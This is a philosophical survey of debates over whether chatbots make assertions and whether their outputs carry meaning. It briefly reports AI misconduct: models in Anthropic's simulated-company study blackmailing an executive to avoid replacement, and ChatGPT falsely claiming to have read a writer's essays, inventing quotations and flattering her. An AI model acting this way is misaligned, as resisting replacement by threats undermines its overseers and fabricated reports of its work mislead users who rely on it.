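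The company is the most natural candidate for legal purposes, as Air Canada found when it had to honour a fare policy its chatbot had invented. Some philosophers accordingly treat the chatbot as a proxy. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, who compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. The father makes the request through her. But he knows that he wants flour, whereas nobody at the company has any opinion about this user's mole. The comparison works better for an organisation that has endorsed a system's output in advance, such as a police department that uses an automated system to issue traffic fines.

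Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn raise a further problem for the proxy view. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays it, but a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes claims of her own about what her employer thinks, and needs the abilities of any other speaker. A chatbot that composes a reply about a particular mole is closer to the spokesperson, so calling it a proxy leaves open whether it has those abilities. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also objects that the proxy view fails to say who is responsible. In his view, responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

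Often the user is the speaker. If someone asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint to her landlord, approves the draft and sends it, she has complained to the landlord. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a strict Gricean can treat the model in such cases as an instrument of the human speaker. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) suggest in *Transforming Agency* that a person and a model working together can produce a "midtended" form of agency, which is closer to intentional agency than what earlier tools made possible. Neither idea fits the mole example, because the user asked for the advice and isn't giving it. She would become the adviser if she forwarded the reply to her brother.

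A human adviser chooses her words, means them and is accountable for them. With a chatbot, these roles are split: the model selects the words, the assistant character appears to mean them, and the company is accountable for them, if anyone is. Much of the disagreement about who is speaking arises because people weigh these roles differently.

### Arguments that chatbots cannot perform speech acts

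In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Reto Gubelmann starts from the premise that using language is, apart from niche uses, a way of acting. Acting requires intentions, and Gubelmann holds that only autonomous organisms can have them. On this account, a language model is a mechanism that serves external purposes, so it cannot act and therefore cannot advise or assert.

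Since then, developers have turned chatbots into agents that plan, use software and correct their own mistakes over long tasks. If acting depends on how a system behaves, it is now hard to deny that these agents act. But no behaviour can refute the premise that only an organism can have intentions, because that premise is about what kind of thing a model is. This premise also needs the most defence, since anyone who thinks an intention is a state that guides a system towards a goal will reject it. Gubelmann means his "for now" sincerely, as he thinks the transformer design may be a first step towards machines that organise themselves.

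Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, leaves open whether models have intentions. He denies only that they can have intentions about other people's minds. His argument has four premises:

1. No system can learn causal relations from purely statistical data unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and standard language models start with none.
2. A theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, is a theory about what mental states cause and what causes them.
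3. A system without a theory of mind has no concept of belief or intention, so it can't intend to change what someone believes, or to have its own intention recognised.
4. Speech acts require intentions of this kind.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the local church had prayed for it during the previous month. Prayer might have caused the rain. The economists who studied the records think instead that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. If they are right, then

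P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

where "do" means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen, whatever the weather. The record of what accompanied what fits both explanations.

Language models have more evidence than such a record provides. Their training text includes reports of experiments and explicit causal claims, among them the economists' explanation of the prayers. An agent that changes a line of code and runs the program also gets the result of its own intervention. Pearl's point about purely statistical data therefore doesn't show that these systems cannot learn about causes. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and assumes it to see what follows. He also admits that his fourth premise excludes theories on which an assertion merely expresses a belief, since a speaker might express a belief without having the concept of belief.

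Models do well on tests of theory of mind, which is the obvious objection to Tiehen's view. In one study he cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order mental states (what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that a model can learn how words like "belief" and "pain" go together in text without inferring anything about the hidden states they describe. This reply could explain away almost any score, but he also makes the riskier prediction that a system with a theory of mind would use it to get what it wants. He says that regular lying or blackmail would be far more compelling than test results, and that the evidence for such behaviour is "very underwhelming".

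By that standard, later evidence counts against him. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. Given information that they were about to be replaced, they often threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The set-up was artificial, and the models may have been playing the familiar part of the rogue AI. But to select whom to threaten and with which secret, they had to use information about what the executive wanted to hide.

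*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that language models cannot make assertions because assertion requires the ability to cooperate, which they lack. Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean the way people pass on knowledge when they give each other their word. A cooperative speaker takes the hearer's goal properly into account in deciding what to say, and acts accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity, anyone who shows this respect is owed it in return, since someone who benefits from a partner's consideration and gives none back is "mooching". We don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and are therefore not cooperative speakers.

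The weak point in the argument is the inference from what we owe models to what they can do. Many current models write out what a user seems to need before they answer, which looks much like taking the user's goal into account. If this counts as discursive respect, then either we owe these models something or respect doesn't always demand reciprocity. One could reply that respect demands reciprocity only when the other party has something to lose. But Almotahari holds that mooching can be unfair even if it doesn't interfere with anyone's goals, which makes this reply less attractive.

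Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar verdict using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that competent speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere. Someone who recommends seeing a doctor about a mole implicitly claims that the mole may be dangerous, that it is her place to say so, and that she means it. Monti argues that chatbots can't make these claims because they have no experience of the world, no social standing as our peers and no inner life to be sincere about. The first reason is weaker now that chatbots can examine a photograph of the mole, but the other two don't depend on such capabilities.

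### Beliefs with nothing to communicate

To be as generous as he can to language models, Frankish adopts Daniel Dennett's view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we must attribute to it to predict its behaviour. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then inferred that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the site of the wedding should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

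Frankish finds no similar reason to attribute to a language model a desire to inform anyone. People want to communicate because they are social creatures who need one another's help, and a model has no needs that informing or warning us would meet. We still have to treat it as saying things for a reason, so Frankish compares it to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if all it wants is to play chess. A chatbot plays what he calls the chat game, in which the aim is to produce replies that would be cooperative by Grice's maxims. It recommends a doctor because that is a good move in the game, and making moves is the only speech act it performs. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

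Frankish recognises that people who talk could also be playing the chat game. He thinks we are entitled to attribute more desires to them because their words fit with so much else that they do. In 2024 this was a good way to distinguish people from chatbots, but it works less well for an agent that says a test has failed, edits the program and runs the test again. Its words now fit with other behaviour, and the desire to chat no longer predicts everything it does. Frankish could reply that the agent still has no needs, but by his own method we should attribute to it whatever desires we need to predict what it will do next.

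### Assertion by degrees

According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn accept that suitable post-training can give a model's output the function of describing the world correctly. But they add that an asserter must be open to sanction by the people she talks to. This means that her audience keeps track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. We can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and people's ratings during post-training shape what it says. But losing credibility can't be bad for a system that has no interests, and Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

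They support the last condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Its credibility is on record and it responds to criticism, yet it doesn't seem to assert anything.

Piwek holds that speaking requires caring about other people's assessments. In July 2024 he asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini gave in every time, even when he was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT offered after each challenge to redo the calculation. He thought both responses were appropriate for a machine but unlike those of a speaker who cared about her contribution. The contrast is somewhat less convincing for ChatGPT, since a careful person might also check her calculation again.

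Williams and Bayne think most of the objections show only that chatbots have the relevant abilities in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may have a hazy idea of what a zoo is, little grasp of other minds and no reputation to protect, but she is already doing something like what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too, although a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses differ from a toddler's. A thermometer does not qualify, because it can't explain its readings, switch between modes or understand anything in a robust sense. The research they cite for belief-like and intention-like representations inside models strengthens their case.

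Critics of Williams and Bayne say that speech acts don't come in degrees, and that one has either promised or not. Williams and Bayne better explain how children learn to assert, since it would be strange if the ability arrived complete on a particular day. But a chatbot's user still needs to know who will answer for bad advice. A toddler's parents answer for her until she can do so herself, whereas defenders of the proxy view have not found anyone who does this for a chatbot.

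Leighton draws a sharper distinction, between responding to norms and owning them. A chatbot responds to norms when it corrects a mistake or avoids contradicting itself. To own them, it would have to treat its claims as commitments for which others could hold it accountable. Leighton thinks that chatbots only respond to norms, but that this is enough to make them genuine participants in linguistic practice.

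### Locating communication in the reader

Some theorists think it is a mistake to begin with the speaker. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that the receiver completes an act of communication by understanding it. In Fenoglio's account, only the receiver judges whether a chatbot's output is correct, only human beings are accountable for it, and it has practical standing only if people take it up. The recommendation to see a doctor thus becomes part of a communication when the user treats it as a reason to make an appointment, even if nothing in the machine corresponds to an intention.

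Fenoglio says that these conditions hold however capable the models become. A more capable model therefore can't make the account obsolete, but no test of a model could count against it either. The account also has trouble with what a reply conveys beyond its literal content. If a chatbot tells a user to see a doctor about her mole, whether she should infer that the mole looks dangerous depends on how the reply came about, and in particular on whether the chatbot would have recommended a doctor for a paper cut. She can't learn this from her willingness to act on the reply.

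### The Moore's paradox study

In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard suggests a more empirical approach, in which researchers first say which mental abilities are sufficient for human communication and then check whether a system passes the behavioural tests for them. They can do this even if nobody understands the system's inner workings. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues published a test of one such ability, understanding what an assertion requires of the person who makes it.

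They used a puzzle that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining when she asserts it, and then denies that she believes it. The sentence isn't odd if she is reading it aloud.

Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each of 200 statements, the models judged whether it made sense for a speaker, Robin, to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Like people, the models overall accepted these Moorean sentences less often than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more often than "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". Rewording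 the sentences made little difference. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding a comment, the models accepted the Moorean sentence more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the "that's okay" sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

The models could tell asserting from reading aloud, then, but this does not reveal how they did it. Zheng and colleagues turned to the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation that Gvoždiak considers better suited to predictive systems than Grice's theory. In this framework, a listener works out a speaker's situation s from her utterance u by considering how likely she would be to say u in each situation:

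P(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P(u | s)

A listener who reasons this way should consider only situations in which she thinks a speaker would say the sentence.

The researchers asked about the speaker and the listener in separate prompts, covering 12 situations. In the speaker test, the prompt described Robin's situation, and a model rated how likely she was to say each of four things, including the Moorean sentence. In the listener test, the prompt included what Robin had said, and the model rated how likely she was to have been in each situation.

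The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but can't bring herself to believe it. In the speaker test, most models had her say that the skywalk was not safe and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." In the listener test, many of the same models accepted that she could have been in that situation when she said the sentence they had ruled out. With reasoning on, the models as listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had excluded as speakers, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave consistent answers throughout.

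Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests another explanation for the models' good judgements. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, and do not derive it from what an assertion requires of a speaker.

This fits Tiehen's suspicion that models pass tests by learning how people write about minds. But the speaker test showed that most models expect people to assert what they believe, even against the evidence, so they do connect belief with speech. Some of the mismatch may come from treating the ratings as yes or no. A listener may think that a stubborn doubter would hardly ever say such a sentence, but still think that someone who says it is probably a stubborn doubter. The study did not include the largest commercial models. Every question was about Robin, so it tested whether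 models understand assertion by other people, not whether they assert anything themselves.

### Sincere and performative assertions

Developers have had to decide what counts as a chatbot's own assertion, because they want chatbots to be honest and also to write fiction. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and it applies the rules of honesty to sincere assertions but not to performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speaker and listener know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. (This is unrelated to Austin's use of "performative" for utterances such as "I promise", which carry out the act they name.)

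If a user asks about her mole and Claude recommends a doctor, the recommendation is sincere. If she asks for a short story and a character in it says that doctors are frauds, Claude has not lied, even if it would say otherwise in its own voice. The same is true of a persuasive essay or a list of counterarguments. Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice.

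The distinction between sincere and performative assertions assumes that Claude has first-person views, which its sincere assertions express and its performative ones may not. It also assumes that Claude and the user can both know which kind of assertion Claude is making, which is close to the shared understanding that Grice's followers require for communication. And it treats Claude, rather than Anthropic or the user, as the speaker, even when Claude is playing someone else. Most arguments against chatbot speech acts depend on rejecting at least one of these assumptions.

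Shanahan and colleagues' account raises a more particular difficulty. If Claude is itself a character that the network plays, then the distinction between sincere and performative assertions falls inside a performance. The distinction is still useful. If a scrupulously honest character in a novel acts in a play, readers can easily tell when she is acting and when she means what she says. Anthropic can likewise train a model to keep its answers about moles consistent with its other medical answers, without requiring the same of its short stories, and without first settling whether anyone is sincere. But besides consistency within the character, a user who relies on a sincere answer needs what the assistant says in its own voice to follow the best information the network has.

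The definition also covers only the two parties to the conversation. A user who asks Claude for a one-sided essay against a vaccine knows that the essay does not give Claude's view. If she posts it online under her own name, her readers don't know this, and she is then the one making the assertions.

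## Whether an answer can mean anything without an intention behind it, 2023–2026

In 1982 the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone finding a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand on a beach. She assumes that somebody wrote it. Then a wave leaves a second stanza below the first. Knapp and Michaels argued that she can keep treating the marks as a poem if she decides that the sea is alive or that Wordsworth's ghost wrote them, but that if she decides the waves made them by accident, she should conclude that they merely resemble words. They were arguing against critics who thought a text could have a meaning apart from what its author intended.

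After the release of ChatGPT, the example seemed less far-fetched. In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, which had published the essay, returned to it in an online forum called *Again Theory*. The forum included Hannes Bajohr's "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". By Knapp and Michaels's standard, neither a chatbot's answers nor the marks in the sand are texts.

But the wave's marks look like English by coincidence, whereas a chatbot produces English because it learned from text that people wrote. Most philosophers who think a chatbot's answers are meaningful rely on this difference in some way. They usually claim only that the answers have linguistic meaning. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" might have its ordinary meaning when a chatbot produces it, even if the chatbot means nothing by it.

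### From an ambiguous sentence to every sentence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on the philosophy of language to argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because literal meaning depends on certain intentions that the models lack. Their conclusion is similar to Knapp and Michaels's.

They begin with ambiguity. When Sita, the speaker in their examples, says "A bat is stuck in the window", she could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she believes she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that it is false. If they are right, Sita's intention helped to settle what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

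They allow an exception for people who repeat words they don't fully understand. Sita may overhear the sentence and later report that, according to someone, a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat was meant. The first speaker's intention then determines what she has reported. But if she sees the object herself and can't tell which kind of bat it is, it would be very odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window.

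Pronouns raise the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing the glasses, but readers who know that Sita can only see distant things with her red glasses on will assume that Sita was. Given other background information, one woman could be wearing the other's glasses. The words fit all these situations, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention can determine which one is meant. If a model produced the same words, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. Likewise, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if he is compared with other five-year-olds, but false if he is compared with people in general.

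These examples show at most that some of a model's sentences are indeterminate. To extend the conclusion to all of them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves. The same string could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages, and it means what it does in English only because of the conventions of English speakers. So a speaker, they argue, must connect her words with a particular set of conventions. For instance, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. She can't mean whatever she likes, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car. But without such an intention, they think, even a sentence that seems clear has no meaning.

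This is the weakest step in the argument. An intention may be needed to choose between two meanings but not for the words to mean anything at all. If nothing settles whether a chatbot's "boot" is British or Canadian, the natural conclusion is that the sentence is ambiguous, not meaningless. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on the philosopher Emma Borg to point out that even if conventions arise from speakers' intentions, people may be able to follow an established one without a fresh intention each time.

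### What a model would need

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that Sita have an implicit intention when she speaks, which amounts to the right connection between what she thinks and what she says. She doesn't have to think about conventions. Children use words competently before they know what a convention is. Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the sports equipment. If a belief involving the animal concept leads her to speak, then "bat" refers to the animal.

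This is a much less demanding condition than Grice's, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fail even to meet it. One reason they give is that a model breaks text into tokens that often don't match words, and so loses information about which units carry meaning. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it has no information that its numbers stand for language. They also compare how Sita and a model would answer a question about how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the station is near the university, and she says so because she believes it. The model, in their view, has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

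Their treatment of ambiguity also depends on the claim that a model represents "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true when the token enters the network, but the attention mechanism then changes its representation according to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain this using the word "racket". During training, the representations of some occurrences shift to predict neighbouring words such as "tennis" and "serve", while others shift to predict "din" and "banging". There is strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way.

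A model can have different internal states for the two meanings of "bat", and these states affect what it writes next. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, this seems to be at least part of what an implicit intention requires. They could reply that neither state is a concept of a bat, because the model has only sorted words by which other words they appear with. The disagreement would then be about what it takes to have a concept, which the examples of ambiguity don't settle.

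### Deference, logic and photocopies

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel. Lucy had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is wrong, yet when she repeats the claim to her maths teacher she is still talking about Peano. She got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to things in the same way, because the words in its training text also have a history of meaningful use.

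Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deferring to other speakers also requires an intention. They quote the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain leading back to the original naming. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as before. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had foreseen this objection. They thought the intention would have to be very slight, perhaps just an intention to take part in a linguistic community, and saw no clear argument either way about whether models could have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention could not determine which of the two meanings of "bat" applies.

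A word might instead get its meaning from its role in reasoning. On this view, someone means *and* by "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Models conform to these rules, so their "and" might have its usual meaning even if they know nothing about the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many things have the same structure, including an electrical gate whose output is on only when both inputs are on, and the gate isn't making a claim. They think the structure amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B already express propositions, and they have argued that a model's sentences don't. This objection will persuade only readers who accept their main argument, because someone who explains meaning by roles in reasoning would say that the model's other words get their meanings in a similar way.

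Hattiangadi and Schoubye use pretence to explain how people can learn so much from chatbots' answers if those answers mean nothing. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that bats can. She treats the reply as though a competent English speaker had written it, and takes "bats" to mean the animals because that reading is relevant and likely to teach her something. If she took it to mean cricket bats, she would end up with an obvious falsehood, but she would not have misunderstood the chatbot, because there was nothing to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she attributes to the reply *ersatz* meaning.

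This explains how she chooses an interpretation, but not why reading the chatbot's output as English works so well. She would rarely learn anything true by reading an ant's trails as English. A chatbot's answers are different because it was trained on text by people who used English to write about the world. Its defenders think this connection makes the answers meaningful.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier has no intentions. They think a model's text has a similar derived meaning, even when the sentences are new. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) quotes them as saying that models copy individual tokens from the training data and assemble them in ways that are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

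Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to this. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word statistics as English but whose words have very different meanings. A model trained on this community's writing would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. This suggests that a model responds to statistical patterns rather than directly to meaning, but it doesn't show that the model's outputs are meaningless. A photocopier would also make the same marks from either community's books, and its copies would still mean what the originals meant. A better objection is that a model, unlike a photocopier, writes sentences that have no original. Defenders can answer that the words inherit their meanings individually and then combine, as they do when people say something new.

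### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić think that the right theory of human language already applies to chatbots. In their main example, a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They argue only that this is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and that it is true. They call meaning "a low bar" because a system can produce meaningful sentences without beliefs, intentions or any understanding of the user.

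Stone and Stojnić point out that people who criticise chatbots already assume that the output is meaningful. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT told her it would read them as an editor would, and called one "a stunning piece". When she became suspicious, it insisted it had read every word and quoted some lines as proof. It had not retrieved her essays, and she had not written the lines. They argue that we can call its claim to have read the essays false only if the words were about reading them. Likewise, "a stunning piece" can't be flattery unless it means something complimentary.

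Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the output was false or flattering *as an English speaker would understand it*, and that this is enough to explain the harm. Stone and Stojnić rightly find such paraphrases cumbersome, but a cumbersome description may still be correct. Their more serious objection is that we might have to describe a lot of human speech the same way.

For example, a doctor wants Mary to have her medicine at six o'clock. His watch reads four, so he points to the room he thinks is Mary's and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. If the nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven, she can fairly say she followed his instructions. The doctor's words had a meaning he did not intend. The same thing happens with slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong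 to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false and will lose the point.

Stone and Stojnić explain such slips using psychologists' models of speech production. The concept a speaker wants to express activates an entry in her mental dictionary, and some of the activation spreads to related words. She says the word with the most active entry, so someone thinking of a tennis racket may say "tennis bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić hold that she has used whichever word this process selected, and that which word it is depends on its history. The "racket" used in sports and the "racket" that means noise are different words, because the first goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand and the second to a Middle English word that imitated a sound. Once a speaker has produced a word, it has its conventional meaning whatever she had in mind.

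On this view, what Sita said about the cricket bat was false because she selected the word for the animal, and no further intention is needed to explain why. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also judge it false. Stone and Stojnić argue that models, unlike the wind and the waves, select words, since they learn to distinguish the two kinds of "racket" and their training text connects each with its history. A model doesn't have to take part in the conventions of English for its words to have their ordinary meanings. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

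Pronouns are harder to explain in this way. Stone and Stojnić argue that the structure of a text determines what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz poked Phil if her action was a result of his, but poked Stanley if the sentence describes two similar events. To show that listeners aren't simply working out what the speaker had in mind, Stone and Stojnić use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." A listener looking for the most sensible intention would take "her" to be Thatcher. Instead, people hear the speaker as mistakenly calling Reagan "her", even if the speaker explains at once that "her" meant Thatcher.

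On this theory, if the sentence about the red glasses explains how Sita could see so far, then Sita was wearing them. But if a chatbot wrote the passage, something would have to make that sentence an explanation rather than a description of Maya. Stone and Stojnić would presumably point to how the model selected its words, as they do with "racket", but they don't give comparable evidence for this case. So some of a chatbot's pronouns may have no definite reference, though most of its sentences would still have a meaning.

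Because the standard is low, meeting it is not much of an achievement. Stone and Stojnić say a mindless program that stitched together passages from other texts would meet it too. They add that even if ChatGPT could read like an editor and found Guinzburg's essay stunning, over-the-top praise would still be a bad way to treat her.

### Functions, chains and designers

Grindrod defends a similar conclusion using Millikan's theory, in which a word's function is the effect that explains why people keep reproducing it. A string is a meaningful use of the word if this function helps to explain why the string appeared. The function of "bat" doesn't explain why an ant left a trail that happens to spell the word. It also explains very little about the output of a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one. But a language model has learned a great deal about when and why people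 use a word, and this affects when the model produces that word. Grindrod admits that the function explains the word's appearance in an unusual way here, through a huge statistical analysis of past use.

Grindrod also adapts an account of names by the British philosopher Gareth Evans. Some people, whom Evans called producers, deal directly with the person or thing a name refers to and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers rely on information already in circulation, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that consumers must also intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this condition. The description fits models that can examine photographs less well, but they too rely on people for most names.

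Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give more weight to post-training. They suggest that when people rate a model's answers for truth, the model acquires the function of matching its words to the world. Grindrod finds it odd to make so much depend on a relatively minor stage of training, since base models can already write impressively. Søgaard adds that post-training might leave an already excellent model unchanged. The models before and after would then be identical, but only the second would refer to anything. That is strange, but any theory that bases meaning on history will sometimes treat identical systems differently.

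In June 2025, Steffen Koch published an argument based on Kripke's chains, which he defended in a later reply. People need an intention to keep using a name for the same person because they are free to use it for something else. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch argues that a model doesn't need one, because its developers built it to continue the uses in its training text. This works well for "Madrid", but models sometimes give old names to new things. A chatbot can write a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, and something other than its general design has to explain why the name doesn't refer to the emperor there.

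In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models learn from statistical patterns, and a text-only model cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies that the comparison was about which names models use for which things, not how they do so. That reply seems right, since Kripke's theory was meant to explain how people can refer to someone they have never met.

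Green's own proposal relies on what Austin called a phatic act, the act of uttering words as part of a vocabulary and a grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and would still have uttered a sentence meaning that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Models are good at grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. This argument covers words such as "and" and "all", whereas Koch's covers only names and words for kinds of things.

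Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not uttered the word, and neither did Austin's monkey. Koch thinks this is because the person coughing did not intend to utter it. But Green can exclude the cough for the same reason as the dust, since grammar played no part in producing it. Another of Koch's examples is harder for Green. If an English speaker makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody somewhere happens to have it, the speaker has not referred to that person. Her grammar is flawless, so knowing the grammar of a name is not enough to connect it with anyone. Green seems to need something like Koch's chains to explain names, though Koch still needs something like Green's account for the rest of the language.

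*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the chains and appeals instead to the designers' intentions. It argues that a model uses its training text only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in Kant without caring what Kant meant. In its main example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends them messages headed "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to one of them because of the system the bank's staff set up. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers built it to produce true answers, and they largely succeeded. If an exact duplicate of ChatGPT came into existence by accident, without designers or training on human writing, its outputs would be no more true or false than the wave poem.

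Stone and Stojnić accept that designers' intentions can explain what form letters mean, but not what chatbots' answers mean. The bank's programmers had never heard of Samuel, but they decided that the name in the heading should be the customer's. Nobody made a comparable decision about ChatGPT's words. No designer decided, for example, that it should use "those pieces" to refer to Guinzburg's essays. The designers' general aim doesn't determine what a particular answer is about, so the conventional meanings of the words have to determine it.

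Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose to revise the theory of meaning because they think philosophers have modelled it too closely on human beings. In a 2021 book, they suggested that a name used by a system can refer to the main causal source of the information associated with that name in the system's training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a famous boxer may be the main source of what a model has learned about the name "Muhammad". A chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer.

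By 2025, Cappelen and Dever were defending what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that has beliefs and desires, makes assertions and asks questions. They start from the way people ordinarily interpret ChatGPT, which they consider very reliable, and want to adapt theories of mind and language to fit. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT, or where Grice went wrong. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell when ChatGPT has such an intention, or what the intention is.

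### Names that a model makes up

A model can't inherit the meaning of a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a new name to a real historical figure and describe the person. It chose the name "Marion Starlight" and described someone who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and that it can do so only if GPT-4 intended to refer to him.

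Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who plays the same game and gives much the same description, but who was thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and had mixed up the facts. They say her text is still about Robespierre, so her intention doesn't determine what the text refers to.

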